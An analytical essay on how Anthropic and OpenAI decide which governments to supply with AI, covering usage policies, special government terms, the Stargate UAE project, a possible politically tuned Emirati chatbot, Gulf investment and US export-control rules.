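All of these governments may still use Claude for most routine administration. A government may use it to recommend who should receive a benefit or asylum if the applicant learns that AI played a part and a qualified person reviews the recommendation. An agency may grant a benefit without this review where the law permits. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, but an official in an unelected government may formally have that authority and be afraid to use it.

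In one respect, the policy treats every government's laws alike, regardless of how they were made. Users may not break "any other applicable laws or regulations" in their jurisdiction. Where insulting the president is a crime, a resident who asks Claude to help write a satirical article about him seems to breach Anthropic's terms as well as the criminal code. Anthropic may well decline to enforce the term in such a case. But the wording makes no exception for laws that suppress criticism, which is strange because the policy also forbids customers to help governments censor.

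The policy allows the phone company's customer assistant, as long as the assistant tells callers that they are dealing with AI. In principle, the policy also allows the company to search its own systems for security flaws. It prohibits the filter for criticism of the president. However, it would allow a spam filter as content moderation, and an engineer could make that filter block criticism instead by changing its instructions. Anthropic might detect the change through its monitoring of the public service, and could then suspend the account or end the contract.

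Anthropic can end an ordinary business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to supply the customer. Disputes with customers outside Europe go to an arbitrator in San Francisco under California law. Under Project Nimbus, by contrast, Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel that they would not restrict its use of their services. A foreign ministry that signed Anthropic's standard terms would depend heavily on the company's goodwill, so a large state customer has good reason to ask for different ones.

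### Special terms for governments

Anthropic's usage policy allows it to relax the bans in contracts with "certain governmental customers" and fit the restrictions to each customer's public role and legal authority. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's remaining restrictions and other safeguards are adequate to limit the harms the policy addresses. An earlier version of the policy contained the same clause.

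The practice began in 2024, when Anthropic made two Claude models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon. Anthropic had written exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies" that wanted to analyse foreign intelligence with legal authorisation, for example to detect sabotage or give early warning of military action. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a relatively low level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model might be. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were much wider and allowed offensive cyber operations.

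In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic expressed the hope that AI would help "elected governments" serve their people, but the clause doesn't require a government to be elected. Its wording would allow Anthropic to offer special terms to the Saudi interior ministry or refuse them to the German one. Anthropic may apply a test of democracy in private, but a government would have to ask whether it qualifies.

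The clause partly defers to governments. Their legal powers help determine what Anthropic will allow, so an agency with a lawful intelligence mission can get terms that a private company cannot. But Anthropic also judges the safeguards, which makes the clause more demanding than the Pentagon's "all lawful uses", which would have left the law as the only limit. The safeguards condition matters most for an unelected government, which can give its own agencies any legal authority it likes.

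Outsiders know a good deal about Anthropic's terms for the US military because the two sides went to court over them. No comparable public record exists for foreign customers. If an elected foreign government obtained permission to analyse its residents' communications, those residents would have no obvious way to find out. Publishing the special terms, or at least the names of the governments that have them, would give voters some of the information they need for the argument for deference to hold.

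The people who exercise "Anthropic's judgment" are less answerable to shareholders than critics of company executives often assume. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a trust of financially disinterested members that can generally choose a majority of the board. A company set up by the seven co-founders was to hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote through a separate class of shares. These arrangements may protect a decision to turn down a lucrative government contract, but they also mean that neither the public nor most of the company's investors could easily reverse a decision to accept one.

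The phone company might argue that it is a governmental customer, a term the policy doesn't define, because the state owns most of it. Even if Anthropic agreed, and a telecommunications law required operators to block insults to the president, the filter would probably not qualify for an exception. Anthropic kept its censorship ban when it wrote exceptions for American agencies, and it is hard to think of a safeguard that would make political censorship harmless.

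### Access to the strongest models

A customer with an account and a permitted use may still not get the model it wants. Anthropic blocks some sensitive requests automatically, but customers can apply for looser safeguards through special programmes, including one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The usage policy mentions "program-specific eligibility criteria" but does not list them.

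Developers can also withhold an entire model. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) noted that Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. Later, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two models. It then allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported.

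Developers have a sound reason to be stricter here than with the country list. If Anthropic supplies an ordinary chatbot to the wrong customer, it can close the account, and the damage is likely to be small. But a customer that has used a strong cyber model to find a hundred flaws in other people's software still knows about those flaws after its account is closed. The developer therefore needs to know a good deal about the customer before granting access.

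The phone company's search for flaws in its own network would have to pass this filter. The company has a legitimate need, because foreign spies attack phone networks everywhere. But the government that owns it might want to break into journalists' phones, and the company's engineers could learn how to do so while defending the network. A careful developer might let the company scan a fixed list of its own machines but refuse it general access. Little is publicly known about how often developers make such arrangements, or whether they ask about a state's treatment of journalists when they do.

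### Running a model on a foreign state's territory

Governments often want a model to run inside their borders for security and legal reasons. Anthropic offers some customers a version of this through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the places where customers can keep both their data and the model's processing: Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia. Nearly all of these places hold competitive elections, although Singapore's ruling party has never lost power. The list includes no Gulf states. The choice of places may reflect caution about autocracies, but it may equally reflect where the cloud companies have enough machines and customers. The phone company could still use the global service, which sends requests to whichever region has spare capacity.

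In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help states build data centres on their own territory and provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. OpenAI has worked on such a version for the United Arab Emirates, among other places. OpenAI and partner countries would also put money into a national fund for start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. OpenAI was aiming for ten projects in the first phase.

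OpenAI (2025) presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", in contrast to authoritarian versions that would help rulers consolidate power. It gave three examples of what democratic AI involves: people are free to choose how they work with AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. These principles concern how a country uses AI and do not require it to hold elections, so a monarchy could promise to respect all three and join.

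OpenAI could defend a test of conduct as the more useful one, since an elected government can use AI to amass control and a mild monarchy might refrain. However, conduct has to be checked. If an elected government breaks its promise, journalists and opposition parties may expose it. Under an unelected government, OpenAI might have to rely on its own monitoring or on the ruler's word. The test therefore needs more outside checking in the countries where it is hardest to do.

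Later in May 2025, OpenAI published its approach to security for the programme. It promised to protect its models with measures such as hardware-backed security and strong encryption, and to guard against physical attack, insiders and hackers. Nobody would gain access to its models or internal systems without its direct approval, and OpenAI would keep monitoring anyone it approved. It would also assess each new model's risks before deploying it, because some advanced models might be too dangerous for certain locations under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for assessing severe risks.

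These are sensible precautions, particularly for a data centre in a state that might want to copy the weights. But they mostly protect the model from thieves and intruders, and do much less to protect residents from the government that is paying for the service. A state with excellent guards and loyal engineers could pass the security review and then use the model to sort everyone's messages. OpenAI would have to prevent this through its use restrictions or the broader principles for the programme that it published separately in September 2025.

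The company also relies on the US government. It runs the programme "in coordination with" Washington, consults the officials who oversee export controls, and believes that working closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI. The company's security paper begins with three principles: to extend its lead in technology, to build an international coalition for American-built democratic AI, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States.

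In effect, OpenAI gives weight to the US government's judgement when choosing which other governments to supply. There are good reasons to do so. American officials know things about foreign armies and intelligence services that a company cannot, and a company that ignored them would be making its own foreign policy. American voters can also, in principle, remove those officials, though few people choose a president on the basis of data-centre agreements.

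The people with most at stake in a deal to supply AI to a foreign government usually live in that country and can't vote in American elections. Washington may approve a partner because it buys American technology, hosts an American base or opposes China, but approval on these grounds isn't evidence of how the partner treats its dissidents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify what coordination with Washington involves. It could mean that OpenAI only has to inform officials, or that they can veto a deal. Even under a veto, OpenAI could turn down a customer that Washington had approved.

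The phone company would probably struggle to join OpenAI's programme for national governments. If its government applied instead, OpenAI's security staff would ask whether the Chinese shareholder's engineers could get near the servers. The shareholder's 45 percent stake was small enough to meet Anthropic's ownership threshold, but it might become the main obstacle at OpenAI.

### Suppliers that apply fewer or different filters

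After its experience with Israel, Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them. The published rules at Anthropic and OpenAI do not clearly include such a check. Unlike a country list, this kind of review can take account of a particular agency's record.

A specialised company can set a stricter rule from the start about which regimes it supplies. Helsing, a European defence company, says that it serves democracies. A firm that sells military software to a few states can study each buyer, and it loses few civilian customers by turning one away. Anthropic and OpenAI could not study each of the millions of people and companies that use Claude and ChatGPT, but they could study each government that asks for special terms. A company that promises to serve only democracies must still decide what to do if a customer's elections stop being fair halfway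 through a ten-year contract.

Developers that publish their weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen, give up most of these choices. If an American developer refuses the filter, the phone company's obvious alternative is an open-weight model, because a model does not have to be near the frontier to recognise a joke about the president.

### What the filters select for

Developers screen customers by whether voters can remove the customer's government, whether that government is hostile to the United States, and whether serving the customer could break the law. These features often coincide, but not always.

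| Filter | Regime type | Hostility to the United States | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported-country list | Weak link; many autocracies are on it | Strong link | Strong link |
| Anthropic's ownership test | Prominent in the stated reasons, but only as strong as the country list in practice | Strong link | Some link, mainly through foreign laws that compel companies |
| General use restrictions | None; the same bans apply to all | None | Some link, through local law |
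| Special terms for governments | No published requirement | No published requirement | The customer's legal powers count |
| Access to the strongest models | No published requirement | Strong link when the US government takes part | Strong link when the US government takes part |
| OpenAI's reviews and coordination with Washington | Part of the stated aim, but not of the security checks | Strong link | Strong link |

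Legal risk has probably become more important since June 2026. Zhou noted that Anthropic's prospectus warned of further US restrictions on its models, which might last longer or cover more products than the June order. The company may need official permission to let people of certain nationalities use some of its technology, even inside the United States. Washington might also restrict sales to customers with links to China, and Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported a more general warning that governments' actions and attitudes could reduce the company's revenue and harm its reputation. A company with these worries has a strong incentive to refuse any customer that might anger Washington, but a much weaker one to refuse an autocracy that Washington likes.

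Developers that cite democracy when they refuse to supply China may be sincere. China is both the most capable autocracy in AI and the main rival of the United States, so a developer that worries chiefly about China may see little need to separate the two concerns. The distinction matters for customers such as the Saudi and Vietnamese governments, which are autocratic but are not major rivals of the United States. A developer that refuses China because China's rulers are unaccountable should be at least uneasy about giving those governments special terms. A developer that refuses China because it threatens the United States can supply them without that unease, but it should describe its policy as one of national security.

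The phone company would get its customer assistant and perhaps a narrow tool for testing its network, but Anthropic would refuse the filter. That outcome seems about right, and it follows almost entirely from the rules on use, which apply whether or not a government is elected. Regime type would matter more if the government itself asked for special terms, because the developer would then have to decide whether to trust that government with uses the general policy forbids.

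Developers could publish a requirement for that stage without removing anyone's access to the ordinary service. Anthropic might say, for example, that it relaxes its surveillance and law-enforcement rules only for agencies that answer to a freely elected legislature and independent courts. Some governments would take offence, and people would argue about borderline cases such as Singapore. The requirement would also apply to the United States, and a developer that depends on Washington's permission to sell abroad may not want to judge whether its own government still qualifies.

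## The United Arab Emirates: one non-democratic customer in detail

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, and its residents cannot vote their rulers out. Its agencies and state companies use OpenAI's models, and it is building one of the largest data-centre projects outside the United States with OpenAI as a partner. A fund its rulers control owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

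Much of this business involves companies chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. They include G42, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate that leads the country's AI projects, and MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 helped to found. He also leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund, as Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*.

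The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* describes the UAE as a country without political parties, a free press or open elections, where speech that damages "national unity" can lead to life imprisonment or execution. The US State Department, in its human rights report for 2024, found credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living in other countries. Freedom House, an American research group, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100 for freedom.

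The Emirati authorities may already have had something like the message-sorting tool from the earlier example. In 2019 the New York Times reported that they were spying on users of a messaging app called ToTok. The following year, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the app to G42 and Sheikh Tahnoun. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told Wired that AI analysed all of ToTok's calls and messages for whatever the government considered suspicious. This claim rests on one unnamed source, and G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, but any developer considering working with G42 has good reason to ask about the claim.

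### Stargate UAE

On 22 May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The partners were G42, the American companies Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate UAE was the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI had presented earlier that month as a way to spread "democratic AI". In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and looked forward to a "democratically powered AI network".

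The plan was for a cluster of machines drawing one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. The cluster would be part of a five-gigawatt campus that the two countries' presidents had unveiled a week earlier. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. OpenAI also noted that the UAE had committed earlier in the year to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy.

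Ordinary residents were also to benefit, because the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the whole population would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, but in its announcement OpenAI promised only that people across the country would be able to use its technology.

The government stands to gain more. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. That would include the police and the intelligence services. OpenAI expects that the cluster could serve people up to 2,000 miles away, or as much as half the world's population. Most of its users might then live outside the UAE, in countries that had no part in the agreement.

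### What Washington asked for

Nvidia could not ship its best chips to the UAE without a licence from BIS, the US export control agency. The two governments had first agreed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, on which the campus depends. According to EnterpriseAM, the new data centre was to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, containing an estimated 100,000 chips, and a parallel export agreement could allow the UAE 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Such an agreement makes licences much easier to get, but the seller still needs them.

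In return for that access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Washington also discussed ways to stop the technology from reaching China, including "data embassies", zones where the host country's data laws do not apply. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the agreement a "gold standard" and a benchmark for securing models, chips and data.

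Like OpenAI's security rules for the programme, these reported terms protect the technology but do little for residents. A data embassy might prevent an Emirati court from seizing a foreign company's files, but it would not protect a blogger whose messages the security service had fed into a model.

### Building a data centre in a war

The Gulf's reputation for safety suffered in 2026. Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops.

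By September, Emirati officials were redesigning the project. Four sources told Reuters that most of it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. The officials were considering air defences, underground buildings, and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

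The mention of military data matters because much of the case for supplying unelected governments depends on keeping civil uses separate from security ones. Some military uses would be easy to defend. A model that helped identify incoming drones would protect everyone in Abu Dhabi, including the people its government represses. But a state under attack has more reason than usual to take over powerful computers on its territory. Amodei's warning about large data centres in countries with a weaker rule of law was about deliberate seizure to gain power, though a government could also take the computers in an emergency and keep using them afterwards.

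In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country Forecast* (2026) described the first phase, of 200 megawatts, as "supposed to be live this year". OpenAI's models were already running in the country by then. The company has offered to store customers' data in the UAE since 2025, and has now added what it calls inference residency. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, the prompts, the answers and the chips running the model stay in the Emirates. Those chips need not be at the Stargate site.

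### A ChatGPT for the government

In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI and G42 were developing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might come with restrictions on content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The two sides were still working out the details, and OpenAI did not say that it had agreed to this.

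Producing such a version does not require building a model from scratch. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text, an expensive stage that gives it most of its knowledge. They then adjust its behaviour in a cheaper stage called post-training, for example by showing it many questions with the kind of answer they want. OpenAI adapts models to a country at this second stage, and according to Albergotti it does so by adding new layers to the existing model. The model has already learned most of what it needs for a dialect from examples in the original text, so a little tuning is enough to make it use the dialect.

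The same method could teach a model to follow a political line. If the training examples included a few hundred questions about the ruling family, each with a respectful answer that left out any criticism, the model would learn to answer those questions that way. It would probably do the same with questions outside the examples, such as one about a prince's business interests. The model would still contain the criticism, because tuning seldom erases what a model has learned. Models are also somewhat unpredictable, and users sometimes find wording that gets around their restrictions, so a determined official might still get the banned answer.

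Tuning a chatbot to avoid a subject is harder to notice than ordinary censorship, such as a government blocking a news site, because readers can see that a page is missing but the chatbot's answer can read like any other. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*, a critical article on OpenAI's programme, reports that executives on the Stargate project spoke of leaving "culturally or religiously sensitive" material out of Arabic datasets and removing "skewed biases". Some of this could be reasonable, since a chatbot trained largely on American text may misunderstand Emirati customs, but the same description would also cover removing reports about political prisoners.

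### OpenAI's promises about localisation

On the day Albergotti's report appeared, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out its rules for adapting models to particular countries, or localisation. The document begins with limits that apply to all deployments, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation, for excluding groups of people or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It also commits to protecting individuals' privacy.

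OpenAI makes further promises for products it provides "directly to consumers", such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI must also mark anything it adds, and people must have easy access to information critical to their safety.

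The Emirati government's version probably falls outside these further promises, because OpenAI would be building it with G42 for officials to use at work. Suppose a nurse in Dubai asks the ordinary ChatGPT how many people the UAE has imprisoned for criticising the government. If Emirati law forbids an answer, ChatGPT must tell her that it has left something out because of the law. An official who asks the government version the same question has no such assurance, and might get an answer that praises Emirati tolerance without disclosing that anything was left out.

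In its post, OpenAI promises to protect objectivity from localisation only in its own consumer products. OpenAI could fairly reply that its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, applies everywhere and requires models to take an objective point of view. But it would have had little reason to limit the promise to consumer products if the promise already covered every government contract.

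The limits that apply everywhere would exclude the worst uses. They clearly forbid the message-sorting tool, as mass surveillance and probably as persecution. They are less clear about a chatbot that follows the government's political line. Drafting flattering speeches about a ruler is ordinary government work, which press offices do for elected governments too. The case is harder when an official asks the chatbot for facts and gets flattery instead. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how OpenAI interprets the word, and the official's superiors may want the chatbot to answer that way.

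OpenAI's promise may not cover students either. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the national curriculum. An education ministry or school would normally choose such a product, so it is not clear that students count as "consumers" in OpenAI's sense. If the history lessons became propaganda, Estonian parents could complain to a free press and vote for another government, whereas Emirati parents would depend much more on OpenAI's promise.

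OpenAI could close most of this gap by extending the rules on facts and disclosure to every version it tunes for a government. Unlike a ban on surveillance, this would not require OpenAI to monitor the customer, because OpenAI does the tuning and knows which answers it has taught the model to give. A customer could still add its own instructions afterwards, and OpenAI would need a way to check those.

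### The agreements of November 2026

An official told Essaid that the Abu Dhabi government's partnership with OpenAI began early in the year (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). Its results became public on 2 November, when Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and Emirati organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), which carries the state news agency's account, does not mention a tuned ChatGPT or a political line.

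It describes a project to turn some of Abu Dhabi's regulations into a form AI can read. A model then helps officials check applications for permits and certificates. The first pilot, already running, deals with food imports. The model traces each assessment to the rule behind it, officials remain responsible for the final decision, and the computing takes place in the UAE.

This is among the least harmful ways a government can use AI. A food importer benefits from a quicker answer and a clear reason for it, whoever rules the country. The design may also restrain officials a little, because it is harder to reject an application on a whim when the file shows which rule applies. But the tool will apply whatever rules the government gives it. If Abu Dhabi extended it to newspaper licences, it would help officials apply the country's restrictions on speech just as quickly and consistently.

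Under the other agreements, ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, and Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to assess investments. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, covers government, business and education throughout the UAE. In *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, Stanciuc (2026) adds that OpenAI and Inception42 will build products together for large Emirati organisations.

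The food pilot is a narrow product that a developer can defend supplying to almost any government. The five-year agreement is much broader, and neither side has published terms that exclude the security services, although OpenAI's general limits on surveillance and persecution still apply. An explicit exclusion would be worth having because the national security adviser chairs the company that owns Inception42.

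### Taking a state's money

The Emirates also supply capital. MGX bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, in a secondary sale that valued the company at $500 billion. The money went to the existing shareholders who sold, not to OpenAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026, the week Altman was in Abu Dhabi, that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

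MGX also invested in Anthropic twice in 2026, joining a $30 billion funding round in February and a $65 billion round in May that valued the company at $965 billion. MGX was one of many investors, and The Intercept thought its stake was probably small. At the May valuation, $1 billion would have bought about 0.1% of Anthropic.

Anthropic had reportedly declined Saudi money before, and Amodei had argued publicly that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Then, in a 2025 message to staff, which Wired obtained, he said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators", called it a "real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

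His reason was competitive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reports that he estimated the capital available in the Gulf at $100 billion or more and believed access to it would greatly benefit Anthropic. The American Bazaar reported that he thought the company should seek only a narrow, purely financial investment. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and dismissed them as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who did not understand the issues.

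Amodei had a point, because taking a government's investment is different from selling it a product. A product gives the government a new ability that it can use on its residents immediately, while an investment gives it a claim on future profits and puts Emirati dissidents in no more immediate danger. Those profits may strengthen the rulers later, but so would profits from an American property company. A developer can therefore consistently accept a state's investment while refusing to sell to its interior ministry.

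An investment instead affects the developer's independence. Amodei accepted in the same message that it would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. That power comes mainly from money the investor has not yet provided, because a company that hopes for another few billion dollars next year has a reason to avoid offending the person who will decide. Shares a fund already owns give it little influence. MGX can sell its Anthropic shares to someone else but cannot take its money back from the company, and the founders' company was to hold a majority of the general shareholder vote.

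A customer has similar power over a developer because it can decline to renew a contract, but the developer can also cut off the customer. OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic because it needs the Emirates for several things at once. Sheikh Tahnoun chairs the company building its data centre, the parent of the company that will help to sell its models, and one of the funds that invest in it. If OpenAI refused to adjust a chatbot to suit the monarchy, it would be refusing someone it might soon ask for money. None of the reports alleges that OpenAI has given way on content for this reason. The company could make such suspicions less plausible by publishing the terms of its government contracts.

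The distinction between customer and investor may be fading at Anthropic too. The Intercept found from public internet records that G42 and MGX had configured their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The records do not show how much the tools are used or for what purpose. An ordinary business account would explain the records, and Anthropic's general ban on surveillance would apply to such an account.

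### The critics and the replies

Many critics object more to the word "democratic" than to the technology. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Preamble that "you can't conflate governments and humans", and that human rights belong to the humans. Duffy thinks a company that equips a government that denies free expression is helping it consolidate control. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who is less hostile, sees real value in AI that serves people in their own languages, but asks how a company partnered with a state will protect human rights when that state makes demands.

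Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, shares Amodei's worry about rulers who no longer need people to carry out their orders. He cites South Korea's failed attempt at martial law, when a woman grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed. The soldier backed down, but an automated police system would feel no shame. Tokson also told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi resembles China in its extensive use of AI surveillance, so he suspects that Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI is more a policy position than a conviction. He nonetheless supports the company's proposals to restrict chip exports to China.

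These criticisms apply more to OpenAI's description of Stargate UAE than to everything it does there. Nationwide ChatGPT serves individuals, who can use it to learn English or understand a medical diagnosis, and OpenAI has promised to tell them when the law requires it to remove something. By Duffy's distinction, this is the best part of the arrangement, and the tuned government chatbot is the worst if it follows the monarchy's line.

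OpenAI has mostly replied to critics by appealing to national choice. In May 2025 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that OpenAI would provide "the engine" and that countries would be "providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). That offer is attractive to a democracy that doesn't want Californian values built into its public services. In the UAE, however, the ruling families make the choices, which is what worries the critics. The localisation rules are a better reply because they set limits that no government may change.

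At the same event, G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, said that countries could use open-source models for tasks such as government services when other options cost too much. His point was about cost, but it also supports OpenAI's decision to supply simple tools. Abu Dhabi could probably check lentil shipments without OpenAI, so refusing to supply the tool would achieve little.

The Trump administration has defended the deals mainly as good for the United States. When China hawks objected that the deals endangered national security, David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, called the investment "hugely beneficial for the United States". This is relevant to the fear that chips will end up in China, but it leaves out the people who live under the Emirati government.

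The State Department's human rights report described their situation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) celebrated the campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. If OpenAI says it deferred to its home government in choosing this customer, it is relying on the department that promotes American exports, even though the State Department had collected the evidence for caution.

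## How export law sorts buyers

The Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian items that also have military uses. A developer can change its own list of supported countries at any time, but it must follow the EAR, and executives who deliberately violate them can go to prison.

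BIS's *Part 732*, the regulations' guide for exporters, lists five facts that determine what the law requires: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons programme. An exporter never has to establish whether the buyer's government was elected, although officials may consider human rights when deciding on a licence.

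Suppose the phone company from the earlier example, with its 45 percent Chinese stake, wants to buy 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models. It also wants a copy of an American model's weights to run on them.

### What the item is

The supplier must first find out whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. They cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips using American machines and software, so shipping those chips from Taiwan to Brazil can require permission from the US government.

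Software and technology that anyone can obtain mostly fall outside the EAR. If an American developer has published its model's weights, the phone company can generally download them without a licence, but sending a copy of private weights abroad is an export.

The supplier then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. An item that is subject to the EAR but not listed goes into a residual class, EAR99, and usually needs no licence unless there is a problem with the country, the recipient or the use. Model weights had their own entry from January 2025 until November 2026. Without it, most private weights probably fall under EAR99, so the chips are now much harder to export than the model.

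### Where it goes

Each entry on the control list gives one or more reasons for control. A gravity meter, for example, is controlled for reasons of national security, missile technology and terrorism. The exporter finds the destination on a chart of countries and checks the columns for those reasons. An X in any of them means the sale needs a licence or an exception. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have stricter rules of their own.

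BIS also sorts states into country groups, which determine many of the exceptions and special rules. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the current members. Group A is for members of international arms-control arrangements and other favoured partners, and its subgroup A:5 receives some of the most generous treatment. Group D is for states that raise concerns about national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, or missiles. Its subgroup D:5 lists states under a US arms embargo, and BIS takes those names from the State Department. Group E is for states that the United States considers supporters of terrorism or has placed under a unilateral embargo.

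Democracies get better treatment than autocracies on average, because A:5 consists largely of European democracies and allies such as Japan and South Korea. But Israel and Taiwan, which elect their governments, appear in D groups that concern the spread of particular weapons. Iraq holds contested elections but is in D:5 with China and Russia.

The United Arab Emirates moved in the other direction in July 2026, when BIS removed it from the groups for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, and added it to A:5 (BIS, 2026). This made more licence exceptions available to the Emirati government as well as to approved companies. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the official reasons are that the UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, supports American security interests, and has promised to protect sensitive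 technology.

These checks are sensible before exporting a missile component, but they have very little to do with Emirati residents, whose ability to remove their rulers did not improve between June and July. BIS also trusted the UAE less with AI than the new group suggests. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that advanced chips still need a licence unless the buyer and every user are on a list of approved entities.

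### Who receives it

A sale to an acceptable country can still need a licence because of the customer. The best-known list of restricted customers is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people. Officials from several departments decide whom to add. A company usually learns of its listing only when it happens, and can apply for removal afterwards. The underlying statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, refers to threats to US national security and foreign policy. In January 2025, BIS listed Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, saying the company had helped modernise China's military.

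Other rules cover whole categories of customer. For a short list of states, including China and Russia, an exporter may need a licence to supply a "military end user" even if BIS has never named that customer. The term covers intelligence agencies and the national police as well as the armed forces. An interior ministry that wants a tool for sorting residents' messages might therefore count as a military buyer if its country is on the list, but as an ordinary buyer if it belongs to an autocracy that isn't.

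Export law also covers recipients inside the United States. If an American developer shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Showing the technology to a Belarusian engineer on a work visa therefore counts as exporting it to Belarus, even if she left because she opposed its government. She stops counting as a foreign person if she receives asylum or a green card. The rule is meant to stop people from taking controlled knowledge back to their home countries, but it treats opponents of an autocracy the same as its agents.

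### Subsidiaries and the Affiliates Rule

Listed companies can try to buy through subsidiaries. For years BIS generally treated a subsidiary as a separate company, free to buy unless it was listed too. A company could set up a new subsidiary faster than officials could list it.

BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. It extends the restrictions on a listed party to any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Their shares count together, so the rule covers a company if one listed party owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

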